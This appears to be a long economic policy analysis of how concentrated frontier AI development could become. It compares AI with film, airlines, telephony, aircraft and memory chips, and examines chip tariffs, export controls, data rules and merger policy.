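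The film companies that came to lead the industry were mostly newcomers. The founders of Paramount, Fox and Universal had all started as cinema owners, while most members of Edison's trust kept making short films and disappeared. The market was therefore open to new competitors for a few years, even though a few firms ended up leading it.

Cinemas that had charged 5 to 10 cents for a programme of shorts were charging 10 to 20 cents for the new feature films by 1914, and later charged 25 cents or more for the best ones.

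Europe's share of the American film market had already dropped to about 20 percent before the First World War, which is usually blamed for the decline of European film. In neutral Sweden, where local producers should have benefited if the war had been the main cause, the American share of the market rose from 5 percent in 1913 to 81 percent in 1919. European companies released as much film in the United States in 1919 as in 1914, but their share became tiny because the market had grown so much.

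The war kept European film companies from raising enough money to keep up with rising American budgets. Afterwards, European countries restricted one another's films and taxed cinemas at 20 to 50 percent. A European producer then had to recover a Hollywood-sized budget from a much smaller home market.

Bakker's measure of market share is a rough one, based mainly on the length of the new films that trade magazines listed each April, so a hit counts no more than a flop of the same length. He claims only that escalating costs explain the decline better than the alternatives do. Later history supports this claim. In *How Hollywood survived*, he finds that the American market grew at least fifteenfold in real terms between 1948 and 2018, and production spending grew fivefold. The four largest firms' share reached its highest level since 1901, despite antitrust action and a sharp fall in the basic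 costs of production and distribution.

### American airlines after 1978

From 1938, a US federal board decided which airlines could fly each interstate route and what they could charge. The number of main airlines fell from 16 in 1938 to 10 by 1974, although 79 new companies had applied to start services. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out these controls.

Many economists expected entry into the airline industry to be easy because an airline could move a plane to a profitable route and withdraw it if fares fell. Airlines therefore became a standard example of a contestable market. Over 100 new airlines started in the two decades after deregulation, according to the Eno Center for Transportation, but most soon closed.

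The five largest airlines had 60 percent of passenger revenue in 1977. Their share fell to 54 percent in 1985, then rose to 69 percent by 1987. The Heritage Foundation's *Status Report* counts nineteen airline mergers between 1985 and 1987. The rise in the top five's share of revenue is hard to reconcile with the report's argument that the major airlines' national shares were still much the same as before deregulation.

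The Department of Transportation could have stopped these mergers. GAO (1988), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the department had approved 26 mergers since deregulation under a policy based on outdated assumptions about how easily new airlines could enter the market.

Limited access to airports was one reason entry was harder than expected. An airline can move its planes to a new route, but it also needs a gate and, at the most crowded airports, permission to take off and land at a given time (a slot). Established airlines held most of the gates and slots. They also organised their flights around hubs, where passengers from many cities change planes. A newcomer flying a single route into a hub had to compete with an established airline that could also fill its seats with passengers from dozens of other cities.

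GAO's *Airline Deregulation* (1999) compared ten airports where gates or slots were scarce with airports of similar size where they were not. Fares were consistently higher at the ten constrained airports. Some of the difference may be due to the kind of people who fly to places such as New York and Washington, but the higher fares are consistent with the bottleneck explanation.

Even so, most passengers gained. GAO's *Airline Deregulation* (2006) finds that the median round-trip fare, adjusted for inflation, fell from $414 in 1980 to $256 in 2005. It fell by 52 percent for trips longer than 1,500 miles but by only 13 percent for trips of 250 miles or less. Deregulation can't explain the whole decline, because fares were already falling before 1978. GAO cites an estimate that fares in 2004 were about 30 percent lower than regulators would have allowed, but that estimate is uncertain because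 nobody knows how regulators would have set fares by then.

Passengers also had more choice on a typical route. The average number of airlines with at least 5 percent of a route's traffic rose from 2.2 in 1980 to 3.5 in 2005. This average can rise even when the country has fewer airlines, if each one flies more of the routes. For example, ten airlines that each fly 22 percent of the routes give an average of 2.2 per route, while six that each fly 58 percent give about 3.5.

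Another series of mergers combined eight airlines into four between 2008 and 2013. GAO's *Mixed News for U.S. Airline Consumer Choice* (2014) reports that four airlines then sold roughly 85 percent of tickets, although the number of airlines on the busiest routes had barely changed since 2007. GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026) reports that the United States has fewer major airlines than at any time since deregulation.

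That 2026 review also shows where mergers raised fares. It picked out three particularly rigorous studies of routes that both merging airlines had flown:

| Merger | Routes studied | Rise in fares |
|---|---|---|
| United and Continental | 9 non-stop routes | 7.8–8.3% |
| Southwest and AirTran | 104 routes | 2.1–5.3% |
| Delta and Northwest | Over 4,000 connecting routes | 0.2–1.8% |

Fares fell by 3 to 9 percent on the 128 routes that Southwest entered after buying AirTran. Airlines for America's *A Better Flight Plan* quotes GAO figures showing that average fares nationwide, including extra fees, were 15 percent lower in 2024 than in 2007 after inflation. Ultra-low-cost airlines expanded over that period, although their costs have risen sharply since the pandemic.

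Mergers best explain why so few airlines carry most of the passengers. The largest airlines' combined share fell for several years after deregulation, then rose when they began buying one another. Scarce airport gates and slots then made it hard for new airlines to replace those that had disappeared.

### Local telephone service after 1996

For most of the twentieth century, a single company owned the telephone line into each American home. After the 1984 break-up of AT&T, that company was usually one of seven regional firms. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 removed the legal barriers to competing with them.

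The Act also required the incumbents to lease parts of their networks to rivals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Local Telephone Competition*, a new company could enter by reselling the incumbent's service, leasing pieces of its network, or building its own. An entrant that leased both the line and the switch could sell telephone service almost anywhere without laying cable.

Investors put a lot of money into the entrants, but many of those that built networks ran out of cash when the technology boom ended. NorthPoint and Winstar filed for bankruptcy in 2001, and XO did in 2002. But the number of lines that entrants served kept growing for another three years, mostly through leasing.

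The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, counted the lines twice a year. The 2004 and 2006 figures below come from the FCC, with those for 2006 taken from its *Federal Communications Commission Releases Data on Local Telephone Competition*. The figures for other dates come from three reports in the trade publication Converge Digest: *CLEC Lines Increased by 14%*, *Mobile Surpasses Fixed Lines in US* and *Latest FCC Data*.

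| Date | Incumbents' lines (millions) | Entrants' lines (millions) | Entrants' share | Mobile subscriptions (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2002 | 163 | 25 | 13% | 136 |
| End of 2004 | 145.1 | 32.9 | 18% | about 181 |
| June 2005 | 144.1 | 34.1 | 19% | 191.3 |
| End of 2006 | 138.8 | 28.7 | 17% | 229.6 |
| End of 2007 | 129.7 | 28.7 | 18% | 249.2 |

The FCC left out many small companies before June 2005, so the earlier rows are slightly less complete. That does not explain the fall after that date, when entrants lost more than five million lines in eighteen months.

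Entrants lost leased lines because the leasing rules changed. In 2004 a federal court rejected the FCC's rules on leasing switches, and the FCC then phased out the duty to lease them at prices based on cost. Entrants' leased or resold lines fell from 25 million in June 2005 to 17 million at the end of 2007. Over the same period, the lines they ran over their own connections to customers grew from 9.1 million to 11.7 million. Most of those lines belonged to cable television companies, which already had a wire into the home.

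The incumbents also bought their largest challengers. SBC, one of the regional companies, bought AT&T in 2005, and Verizon bought MCI a few weeks later. AT&T's local customers in SBC's territory became SBC customers. By the end of 2006, mergers had reduced the seven regional companies to three.

Control of the local line best explains this history, because companies that depended on leasing lines shrank when leasing became harder, while those with their own wires grew. Mergers then made the loss of competition permanent.

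Economists disagree about whether cheap leasing helped or hurt in the long run. *Structural Simulation of Facility Sharing* (Zarakas 2005) presents a consultancy's model of the industry in which low leasing prices encourage rivals to use the incumbent's network instead of building their own. In the model, higher leasing prices lead to more rival networks but usually also raise revenue per line, which may mean customers pay more. The rise in entrants' own lines after 2005 fits the model, but cable companies would probably have offered telephone service whatever the leasing price.

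Duvall and Ford (2001), in *Changing Industry Structure*, suggested that concentration in local telephony might have a floor of the kind Sutton described. If so, removing legal barriers would not be enough, and regulators might have to stay involved. One of the two worked for Z-Tel, an entrant. Any such floor must have been below the 2001 level of concentration, since entrants gained many more lines over the next four years. Those gains depended on regulation, though, so they don't show that the market could have supported as many firms without it.

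Prices are a poor measure of the effect of entry here, because state regulators still controlled many basic local rates. The incumbents lost the most lines to mobile phones, which didn't need a wire into the home. Telecompetitor's *CLECs Losing Local Loop Market Share* names mobile service as the main reason the total number of fixed lines was falling. But the regional companies owned the two largest mobile networks, so many customers who gave up their fixed line kept paying the same firms.

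### Large civil aircraft after 1979

In 1979 the United States, the European Community and several other governments agreed to abolish tariffs on civil aircraft and their parts from January 1980. Four companies were then selling large passenger jets in the West (Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed and Airbus), and only Boeing and Airbus still do.

Lockheed announced in 1981 that it would stop making commercial airliners. Its TriStar had competed with McDonnell Douglas's DC-10, a very similar plane. Lockheed needed to sell about 500 TriStars to recover its costs and sold 250. Both companies had paid to develop a plane, but the market was only large enough for one of them to recover that expense.

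McDonnell Douglas lasted longer by updating old designs, which was cheaper than developing new ones. But airlines increasingly bought newer planes from Boeing and Airbus. Boeing bought the company in 1997, and the US Federal Trade Commission allowed the deal because it thought McDonnell Douglas no longer had much effect on competition for passenger jets.

Established manufacturers' experience makes entry even harder. A common rule of thumb is that the labour needed to build a plane falls by 20 percent each time a company doubles the number it has built, so the hundredth plane takes less than a quarter as much labour as the first. A newcomer has to sell its early planes at a price set by companies that have already built thousands.

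Airbus did enter the market, but not because of the tariff agreement. European governments created it in 1970 and helped pay for its new models with loans that it repaid out of sales. It won its first big American order, from Eastern Air Lines, in 1978, before the tariffs ended. It first delivered more planes than Boeing in 2003. Tariff-free trade probably helped it grow, but Airbus also depended on decades of public money. Boeing had public help too, through military contracts, government research and tax breaks.

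In 2025 Airbus delivered 793 passenger jets and Boeing delivered 600. If the two companies were the whole market, its Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 5,100. China's state-owned COMAC delivered about fifteen C919s, which compete with the smaller Airbus and Boeing models.

Nobody outside the industry knows what happened to prices. Manufacturers publish list prices, but airlines negotiate large, secret discounts.

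Escalating development costs best explain this case. The merger reduced the number of makers from three to two, but McDonnell Douglas had already fallen too far behind to pay for a new generation of planes. Blocking the merger might have preserved the company's name without keeping a third maker at the frontier.

### Memory chips after 1996

Under the Information Technology Agreement of December 1996, governments representing most of the world's trade in computers and electronics agreed to abolish tariffs on these goods, in most cases by 2000. At the time, about twenty companies made DRAM, a computer's main working memory. Since 2013, three of them, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, have made nearly all of it.

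Most of the others left by selling their memory business or going bankrupt:

- Texas Instruments sold its memory business to Micron in 1998.
- Hyundai took over LG's chip business in 1999, under pressure from the South Korean government, and the combined business later became SK Hynix.
- NEC and Hitachi combined their memory businesses in 1999 to form Elpida, which went bankrupt in 2012 and became part of Micron a year later.
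- Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009.

One maker's DRAM is much the same as another's, so companies compete mainly on price. To lower the cost of each chip, they have to keep building more advanced factories. Such a factory cost roughly $1 billion in the mid-1990s and costs well over $10 billion now. When companies built too many at once, chip prices collapsed, and the companies with the highest costs or the most debt could not pay for the next generation of factories.

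These firms escalated their spending to lower costs rather than to improve the product, which Ellickson showed has the same effect on the number of firms. Mergers also contributed to concentration, but several buyers took over businesses that were already losing money. If a merger authority had blocked every purchase, there would probably have been more bankruptcies instead.

The agreement may have had little to do with the outcome. The United States and Japan, where many of the makers were based, had already abolished their tariffs on chips in 1985. Trade barriers could also return, as in 2003, when the United States and the European Union put duties of about 44 and 35 percent respectively on Hynix's memory chips because they judged that South Korea had subsidised the company.

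Buyers benefited for most of this time. A megabyte of DRAM cost several dollars at the end of 1996 and less than a cent by 2012. Better technology accounts for most of that fall, and competition usually forced the makers to pass the savings on. However, Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices between 1999 and 2002, when the industry still had many more than three companies. Prices rose steeply again from late 2025, as AI companies ordered more memory than the three makers could supply.

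A fourth maker, CXMT, was founded in China in 2016 with state support. It sells ordinary DRAM but has a much smaller market share than the other three.

### How frontier AI compares

| Industry | How much of the cost is sunk | How long imitation takes | Bottlenecks | Mergers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Nearly all of it | Months for a new format, but copyright protects each film | Distribution and cinemas | Many |
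| Airlines | Little, since planes can be resold | Days for a fare, years for a hub | Gates and slots | Many |
| Local telephony | Most of a network, little for firms that lease | Years for a rival network | The line to the home | Many |
| Large aircraft | Nearly all development spending | A decade or more | Few beyond experience and skilled suppliers | Few, but one was decisive |
| Memory chips | Most of a factory | Several years for a newcomer | Specialised machines and patents | Many |
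| Frontier AI | Nearly all research and training, less of a data centre | Often four to seven months | Chips, memory, packaging and power | Few outright, but many partial deals |

Film is the closest match to frontier AI on sunk costs. Films and models both cost a great deal to make and comparatively little to supply to one more customer. Paramount spent 52 percent of its rental income on production in the first half of 1919. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent about 36 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 on compute for training, research and internal use, excluding researchers' pay. Cheap copying also let Hollywood supply the whole world from one place. Bakker contrasts this with cars, where transport costs, tariffs and the need for foreign factories gave European makers time to recover.

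Rivals can copy an AI developer much faster than they could copy a film studio or an aircraft maker. A studio could make a feature as soon as it saw one succeed, but it couldn't hire an actor under contract to Paramount. COMAC began the C919 in 2008 and didn't carry paying passengers on it until 2023, while Moonshot was only about four months behind the AI leaders. In Sutton's model, faster imitation makes room for more firms, so AI may support more leading developers than film's history suggests, if they can afford the compute.

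OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies that compete with them, much as new telephone companies rented lines from the established ones. But a developer can choose among several cloud providers, whereas a home had only one telephone line. The makers of scarce memory chips also have less reason than a telephone company did to shut out a new developer, because they don't sell frontier models themselves.

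Airline mergers took only two years to undo the fall in concentration that followed deregulation, and mergers could also undo the effects of opening AI markets. No two leading AI developers have merged, but they could still become less independent through partial deals, such as the stakes that cloud companies hold in them. A buyer can use an airline's planes and airport slots at once, while the researchers who make an AI developer valuable can leave after a purchase.

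AI may do much of the research for its next version. No product of the five industries could do that, so these cases don't show how fast a lead gained that way could grow. It is also unclear from them how much any single reform achieved, because technology, wars and public subsidies changed the same industries at the same time.

Prices do not reliably show how many firms can compete at the top. Air fares fell by more than a third and computer memory became hundreds of times cheaper, yet both industries ended up with few leading firms. Cinema tickets became more expensive while newcomers replaced the old leaders. Cheaper AI would therefore not be evidence that another company could build a frontier model.

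## What freer trade does to concentration

Lower trade barriers can both reduce and increase concentration. They let foreign firms sell in a market that local firms used to share, which gives buyers more choice. They also move sales towards the firms with the lowest costs or the best products. Weaker firms close, and the survivors have more reason to spend on research.

### One opening, three measures

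If two equal countries, each with three identical firms, remove every trade barrier between them, only four of the six firms can cover their entry costs, as in the fixed-cost model. If two firms survive in each country, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) rises or falls depending on which firms it covers.

| Firms counted | Before opening | After opening |
|---|---|---|
| Producers in one country | 3 firms, HHI 3,333 | 2 firms, HHI 5,000 |
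| Sellers a buyer can choose from | 3 firms, HHI 3,333 | 4 firms, HHI 2,500 |
| Producers in both countries | 6 firms, HHI 1,667 | 4 firms, HHI 2,500 |

A minister worried about national industry and a customer comparing prices could therefore disagree about whether the opening worked, and both would be right.

Real firms also differ in efficiency, which makes the shift in sales larger. In the same model, a firm's share of sales is 1 − c/p, where c is its running cost per unit and p is the market price. The shares add up to 1, so the price equals the sum of the firms' running costs divided by one less than the number of firms. Suppose each of the two countries has two firms with a running cost of 1 and one with a running cost of 1.3. Before opening, the price is 1.65 and the high-cost firm has 21 percent of its home market. With all six firms in one market, the price falls to 1.32 and each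 high-cost firm's sales fall by 86 percent, so it probably could not stay in business. Each low-cost firm produces 54 percent more, so a discovery that cuts running costs by 1 percent now saves it 54 percent more money.

Trade economists usually analyse this selection of firms with a model that Marc Melitz published in 2003. Amiti and Heise (2021), in *U.S. Market Concentration and Import Competition*, use it to show why opening a market to trade can leave its overall concentration unchanged. Concentration falls if small foreign exporters take over the sales of larger domestic firms that close, and rises if large foreign firms replace small domestic ones. The two effects cancel exactly when entry costs are the same for all firms and productivity follows a Pareto distribution, in which most firms have low productivity and a few have very high productivity.

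### What happened in American manufacturing

Bonfiglioli, Crinò and Gancia (2021), in *Concentration in International Markets*, used shipping records that name the exporter of every seaborne import of manufactured goods into the United States in 2002 and 2012. In a summary on VoxEU, they report that the four largest exporters' share of imports in the average industry fell by 8 percentage points over the decade. Among listed American companies, the four largest firms' share of sales rose by 5 points.

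Imports became less concentrated mainly because 75 percent more firms were exporting to the United States in the average industry. The leading exporters also cut their product ranges by 43 percent, compared with 10 percent for the rest. But the leaders' average sales per product rose by 78 percent relative to other firms, so the strongest products increasingly outsold the rest even as the number of sellers grew.

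The study leaves out what American firms sell at home, so it describes competition among importers rather than across the whole American market. The results are also less informative about goods such as chips, because ships carried only about 30 percent of electronics imports by value in 2011.

Amiti and Heise filled the first gap with confidential census data on all sales of manufactured goods in the United States from 1992 to 2012, when imports grew from 10 to 20 percent of the market. They estimated the effect of imports from changes in foreign supply, so that a slump in an American industry would not look like a result of trade. Liberty Street Economics' *Has Market Concentration in U.S. Manufacturing Increased?* (2024), a post by the two on the New York Fed's research blog, gives these results:

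| Outcome | Effect of a 10-point rise in imports' share |
|---|---|
| Largest American firms' share of American production | +2.1 points |
| Share of the American market held by American firms in the top 20 | −3.4 points |
| Share of the American market held by foreign firms in the top 20 | +3.8 points |
| Overall concentration of the American market | +0.4 points (not statistically significant) |
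| Number of American firms | −23 percent |

The country's average industry lost nearly a quarter of its domestic producers, yet the market stayed about as concentrated as before. Most of the foreign firms' gains over the period went to those with small market shares. This is good evidence that imports bring in more sellers, but little reason to expect them to break up a group of leading firms.

### When the winners invest more

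The studies of imports measure who sold what, but not how much trade changed the leading firms' research. *International Trade and Innovation Dynamics with Endogenous Markups* (Cavenaile, Roldan-Blanco and Schmitz, 2022) uses a model to estimate that effect. In the model, each industry has one large firm at home, one large firm abroad and many small local firms. The two large firms invest to become more productive, and success lets them charge a higher markup, the gap between price and running cost.

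Cheaper trade at first forces large firms to cut their prices. But it also makes winning the research race more valuable, especially for firms that are nearly level with their rivals. These firms invest more in research, some pull ahead, and more industries end up with one dominant firm. In the model, set to match American manufacturing, raising trade from 15 to 26 percent of GDP lowered the average markup by 4 percentage points at first, but the markup eventually settled 3.5 points above its original level. Consumers were still better off, because faster innovation raised long-run annual growth by 0.14 percentage points.

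Impullitti, Licandro and Rendhal (2018), in *Technology, Market Structure and the Gains from Trade*, reach a more favourable result with a different model. Lower trade costs reduce markups for most exporters, but the top 0.1 percent face fewer competitors, charge higher markups and do more research.

The two models give different results for the average markup partly because they differ in their assumptions about rivals. In Impullitti and colleagues' model, firms that make the same product are always equally productive, so research can't put one ahead of the others, whereas in Cavenaile and colleagues' model one firm can become more productive than its rival. Cavenaile and colleagues expect a larger market to increase research spending most when rivals are nearly level, as frontier AI developers are. However, their model fixes the number of large firms at two per industry, so it can't predict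 how many AI developers would survive.

Both models calculate what trade would do under their assumptions, so neither is direct evidence that trade raised markups. But Cavenaile and colleagues found that trade grew most in the industries whose markups changed most, whether up or down.

### Tariffs on chips and servers

The United States has charged a 25 percent tariff on some advanced AI chips since January 2026, but it exempts chips for American data centres. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer imports entered the country largely tariff-free in the first half of the year. Start-ups, research and the public sector also have exemptions, as Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Repealing the tariff would therefore do almost nothing for a new American developer.

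The exemption may not last. A government review of the exemption was due on 1 July, but the Commerce Department had not published it by late August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since said that a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The government had still not announced the rate for the broad tariff as of 26 November, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. Taiwan has negotiated a zero rate within a quota and a maximum of 15 percent above it.

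A separate set of proposed tariffs on 14 economies, announced the day before, would also spare servers, chips and most chip-making machines. The main exception is China, whose technology exports would face an additional tariff of up to 10 percent. A final decision is due by 11 March 2027, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*.

If the data-centre exemption ended, everyone would pay more. If imported servers make up $25 billion of the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, a 25 percent tariff would add $6.25 billion. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimates that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. Its estimates are probably too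 high, since its members would pay much of the tariff.

Such a tariff would not necessarily make the market more concentrated, because in Sutton's model a cost that rises by the same percentage for every firm leaves the number of firms unchanged. A tariff with exemptions could increase concentration, because Nvidia or Amazon can promise to use American factories in return for relief, while a start-up that buys 5,000 chips has much less to offer.

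Abolishing a tariff during a chip shortage also has a limited effect on supply. While memory is scarce, a tariff cut in one country would mostly divert chips from other countries, and sellers could keep part of the saving by raising their prices.

### Export controls on advanced chips

American export controls restrict supply much more than the tariff does. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, then partly loosened the restrictions in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's best chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Sales to China could not reduce the capacity available to American customers or exceed half the quantity those customers bought, and a laboratory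 in the United States had to test the chips first.

Large companies did well under the licensing system. The US had approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China by May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD accounted for 272,000 of these, including 150,000 for Tencent. Smaller Chinese developers might still have benefited by renting from Tencent's or Alibaba's cloud, but they would have depended on a competitor.

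Most of the approved chips seem not to have reached Chinese data centres. Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to late October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

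Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised that renting out computing power was a service and did not need an export licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A new rule changed this on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls.

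The rule works as follows:

1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. The limit is equal to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
2. The limit applies to linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid it by dividing its work among them.
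3. The rule also covers chips that a foreign data centre already has. If its owner later begins to provide this much computing power to a restricted customer, it needs permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
4. A third company can't get round the limit by training models for the restricted customer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes this part of the rule.

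Colossus 1, the data centre that SpaceXAI rents to Anthropic, has about 400 times the computing power that the limit allows. A Chinese developer could still rent enough for small experiments, but nowhere near enough for a frontier training run.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as monthly. An American hyperscaler can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian cloud company, and removing this part of the rule would help the local company.

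Lifting the controls on China would take chips away from the leading American buyers, at least while supply is short. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no loss of total revenue because it has a backlog of orders for its newest chips. If Nvidia is right, other customers, many of them hyperscalers, will buy the chips that Chinese developers can't.

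Lifting these controls is therefore the trade reform most likely to add a frontier developer, or at least to keep Chinese ones close to the lead. It would still mainly benefit companies with money and experience, such as Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot. American governments have also imposed the controls for security reasons, which would remain even if competition among developers increased.

### The controls on China as a test in reverse

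If access to chips decides who can build frontier models, developers who lose that access should fall behind. The export controls on chips to China are a rough test of this.

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had 5 percent of the world's AI compute, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what OpenAI alone used. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have increased the Chinese total by about three-quarters. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told Chinese journalists that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. No Chinese model has led the capabilities index since 2023.

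Chinese developers are closer to the lead than you would expect from their compute. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, so a developer with a quarter as much has about what OpenAI had a year earlier. Even if one Chinese developer had used half of all the compute that Chinese companies owned, it would have been about a year behind OpenAI in compute. Yet Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was only about four months behind the leaders.

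More efficient methods explain part of this. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls by slowing the connections between chips. DeepSeek wrote its own low-level code to work around the slow connections and designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It reported that the final training run cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research.

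The controls gave DeepSeek a strong reason to make these improvements, but it might have made them anyway, because every developer saves money by using fewer chips. Years before the controls began, Google's researchers had published work on models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Imitation, smuggling and rented chips may also have kept the gap small.

The evidence that controls encouraged Chinese chip making is more direct. Without Nvidia's best products, Chinese companies had to consider Huawei's AI chips, and Beijing's limits on the H200 gave them another reason to do so. Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips, had warned that the controls would help its Chinese competitors. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. China's chip makers still lack such machines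 for production and are behind in high-bandwidth memory, so domestic chips have replaced only part of what the controls cut off.

The controls therefore probably slowed Chinese developers without keeping them far from the frontier. Nobody knows how close they would have come with free access to chips. The effect of the controls is also becoming harder to judge, because China now refuses some chips that the United States allows to be exported. Models trained in 2027 should provide better evidence of how much computing power matters, because Chinese developers will be much less able to rent it abroad.

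The controls have not stopped new Chinese firms from entering, either. DeepSeek and Moonshot started in 2023, after the first controls. A protected home market may have helped them, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models in mainland China. In the example of two countries with three firms each, six firms stay in business with a trade barrier, but only four do under free trade. Selling China more chips could help its developers, but opening its AI market to American rivals could put some of them out of business. A trade agreement that did both might leave the world with fewer frontier developers.

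### Data, cloud and procurement rules

Other barriers affect where companies can store data and who can sell AI to governments. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally allows personal data to leave the EU only if the destination country protects it adequately or the exporter provides safeguards. China requires a security review for large or sensitive transfers, and foreign cloud companies there must work through Chinese partners.

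Data-localization rules have little effect on the first stage of training, which uses mostly public text. They matter more when a developer wants to serve a bank or hospital that has to keep its records in its own country. If complying costs $20 million per country, a developer selling in 20 countries would pay $400 million. That is about 1 percent of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year, but 40 percent of a $1 billion compute budget. Removing the rules would therefore save a small developer much more relative to its budget.

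The saving would not be enough to pay for a frontier model. A small developer can also reduce the cost of complying with data-location rules by renting local data-centre space from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so the rules can bring those companies extra customers. Relaxing China's rules on foreign cloud ownership would help the same three companies first, since they could afford to expand there.

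Procurement rules can favour local suppliers more directly. France's SecNumCloud certificate, which some sensitive government work requires, limits shareholders from outside the European Union to 24 percent of a certified firm each and 39 percent in total. American companies can still supply the firm's technology. Thales, a French defence company, set up S3NS with Google to sell Google's cloud technology under French control. The rule changed who runs the data centre and who can see the data, but not who supplies the technology.

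Opening government contracts to foreign bidders would give ministries more choice and would mostly benefit the leading American companies. Keeping the contracts closed gives a local developer such as Mistral customers it might otherwise lose. That can keep a local supplier in business, which is useful if a government fears losing access to foreign AI, but the contracts are too small to fund frontier development. Even $1 billion a year from governments would pay for only about nine days of compute at Anthropic's present rate of spending.

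### Stages with a single supplier

Trade reform can't bring in a foreign rival where none exists. Abolishing every tariff on lithography machines would make them cheaper, but ASML would still be the only company that sells the most advanced ones. Open trade can even make a country more dependent on a single supplier, because buyers have no reason to pay for a more expensive alternative at home.

Akimitsu argues that industrial policy, or state support for particular industries, can reduce this dependence because companies and governments created most of it. He finds that processing is more geographically concentrated than reserves for every mineral with reported reserves. China dominates the processing of graphite (HHI 8,649) and rare earths (HHI 8,100). Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ore, which many countries have, so other countries could build refineries. But a private investor would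 worry that China could cut its prices and ruin the project.

A second maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines would be far harder to create than a refinery. Nikon and Canon, ASML's main competitors in older machines, gave up on the technology, and ASML took about two decades to make it work in factories. State support can create a new competitor in a difficult industry, as it did with Airbus and the Chinese memory maker CXMT, but only slowly.

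Governments often pay the existing leader to build in another country. The United States awarded TSMC $6.6 billion towards its chip factories in Arizona. The factories protect American customers if a war or earthquake stops production in Taiwan, but they do not add another chip maker. In advanced packaging, a TSMC plant in another country would leave the HHI at 8,100, while a new company that took 30 percent of the market and left TSMC with 70 would reduce it to 5,800.

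General research subsidies could increase concentration. In *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Scale Economies, and Market Concentration*, Matsumoto (2018) models firms that receive a subsidy for part of what they spend on improving their products. A large firm can spread the cost of an improvement over more sales, so it does more research and gains more from the subsidy. In his model, profit is proportional to (m − c)², where c is a firm's running cost and m is the highest running cost at which a firm can survive. The subsidy intensifies competition, which lowers m. If m falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the profit of a firm with a cost of 0.2 rises from 4 times to 6.25 times that of a firm with a cost of 0.5. Any firm with a cost between 0.7 and 0.8 closes.

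That argument applies to subsidies that every firm can claim at the same rate, such as a tax credit for research. A government can avoid the problem by supporting only a second supplier, but it then has to choose the right company and keep paying if the company falls behind.

New capacity could help AI developers even if it came from an existing supplier. If governments helped the three memory makers expand faster, for example, a new AI developer would get chips sooner and pay less for them. But the leading developers would also buy more chips, which would again raise the number needed to compete with them.

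## Merger control, partnership rules and break-ups

Competition authorities can stop two firms from combining, loosen the ties between firms that work together, or split a firm up. These measures don't add chips, researchers or money to the industry, so an authority can't create a frontier developer from scratch. But it can keep existing firms independent, or stop a supplier from buying a position that would let it shut rivals out.

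In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, which licenses its processor designs to much of the chip industry. Nvidia gave up the $40 billion deal two months later, so Amazon and Google, which base some of their data-centre processors on Arm's designs, don't have to license them from Nvidia. But Arm still controls the designs. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) notes that the FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm is exploiting that control while also competing in data-centre chips.

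### Deals too small to report

Companies usually have to report a merger in advance only if it passes a size threshold. In the United States, the threshold depends mainly on the deal's price. A buyer must report most deals worth more than about $134 million and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing them.

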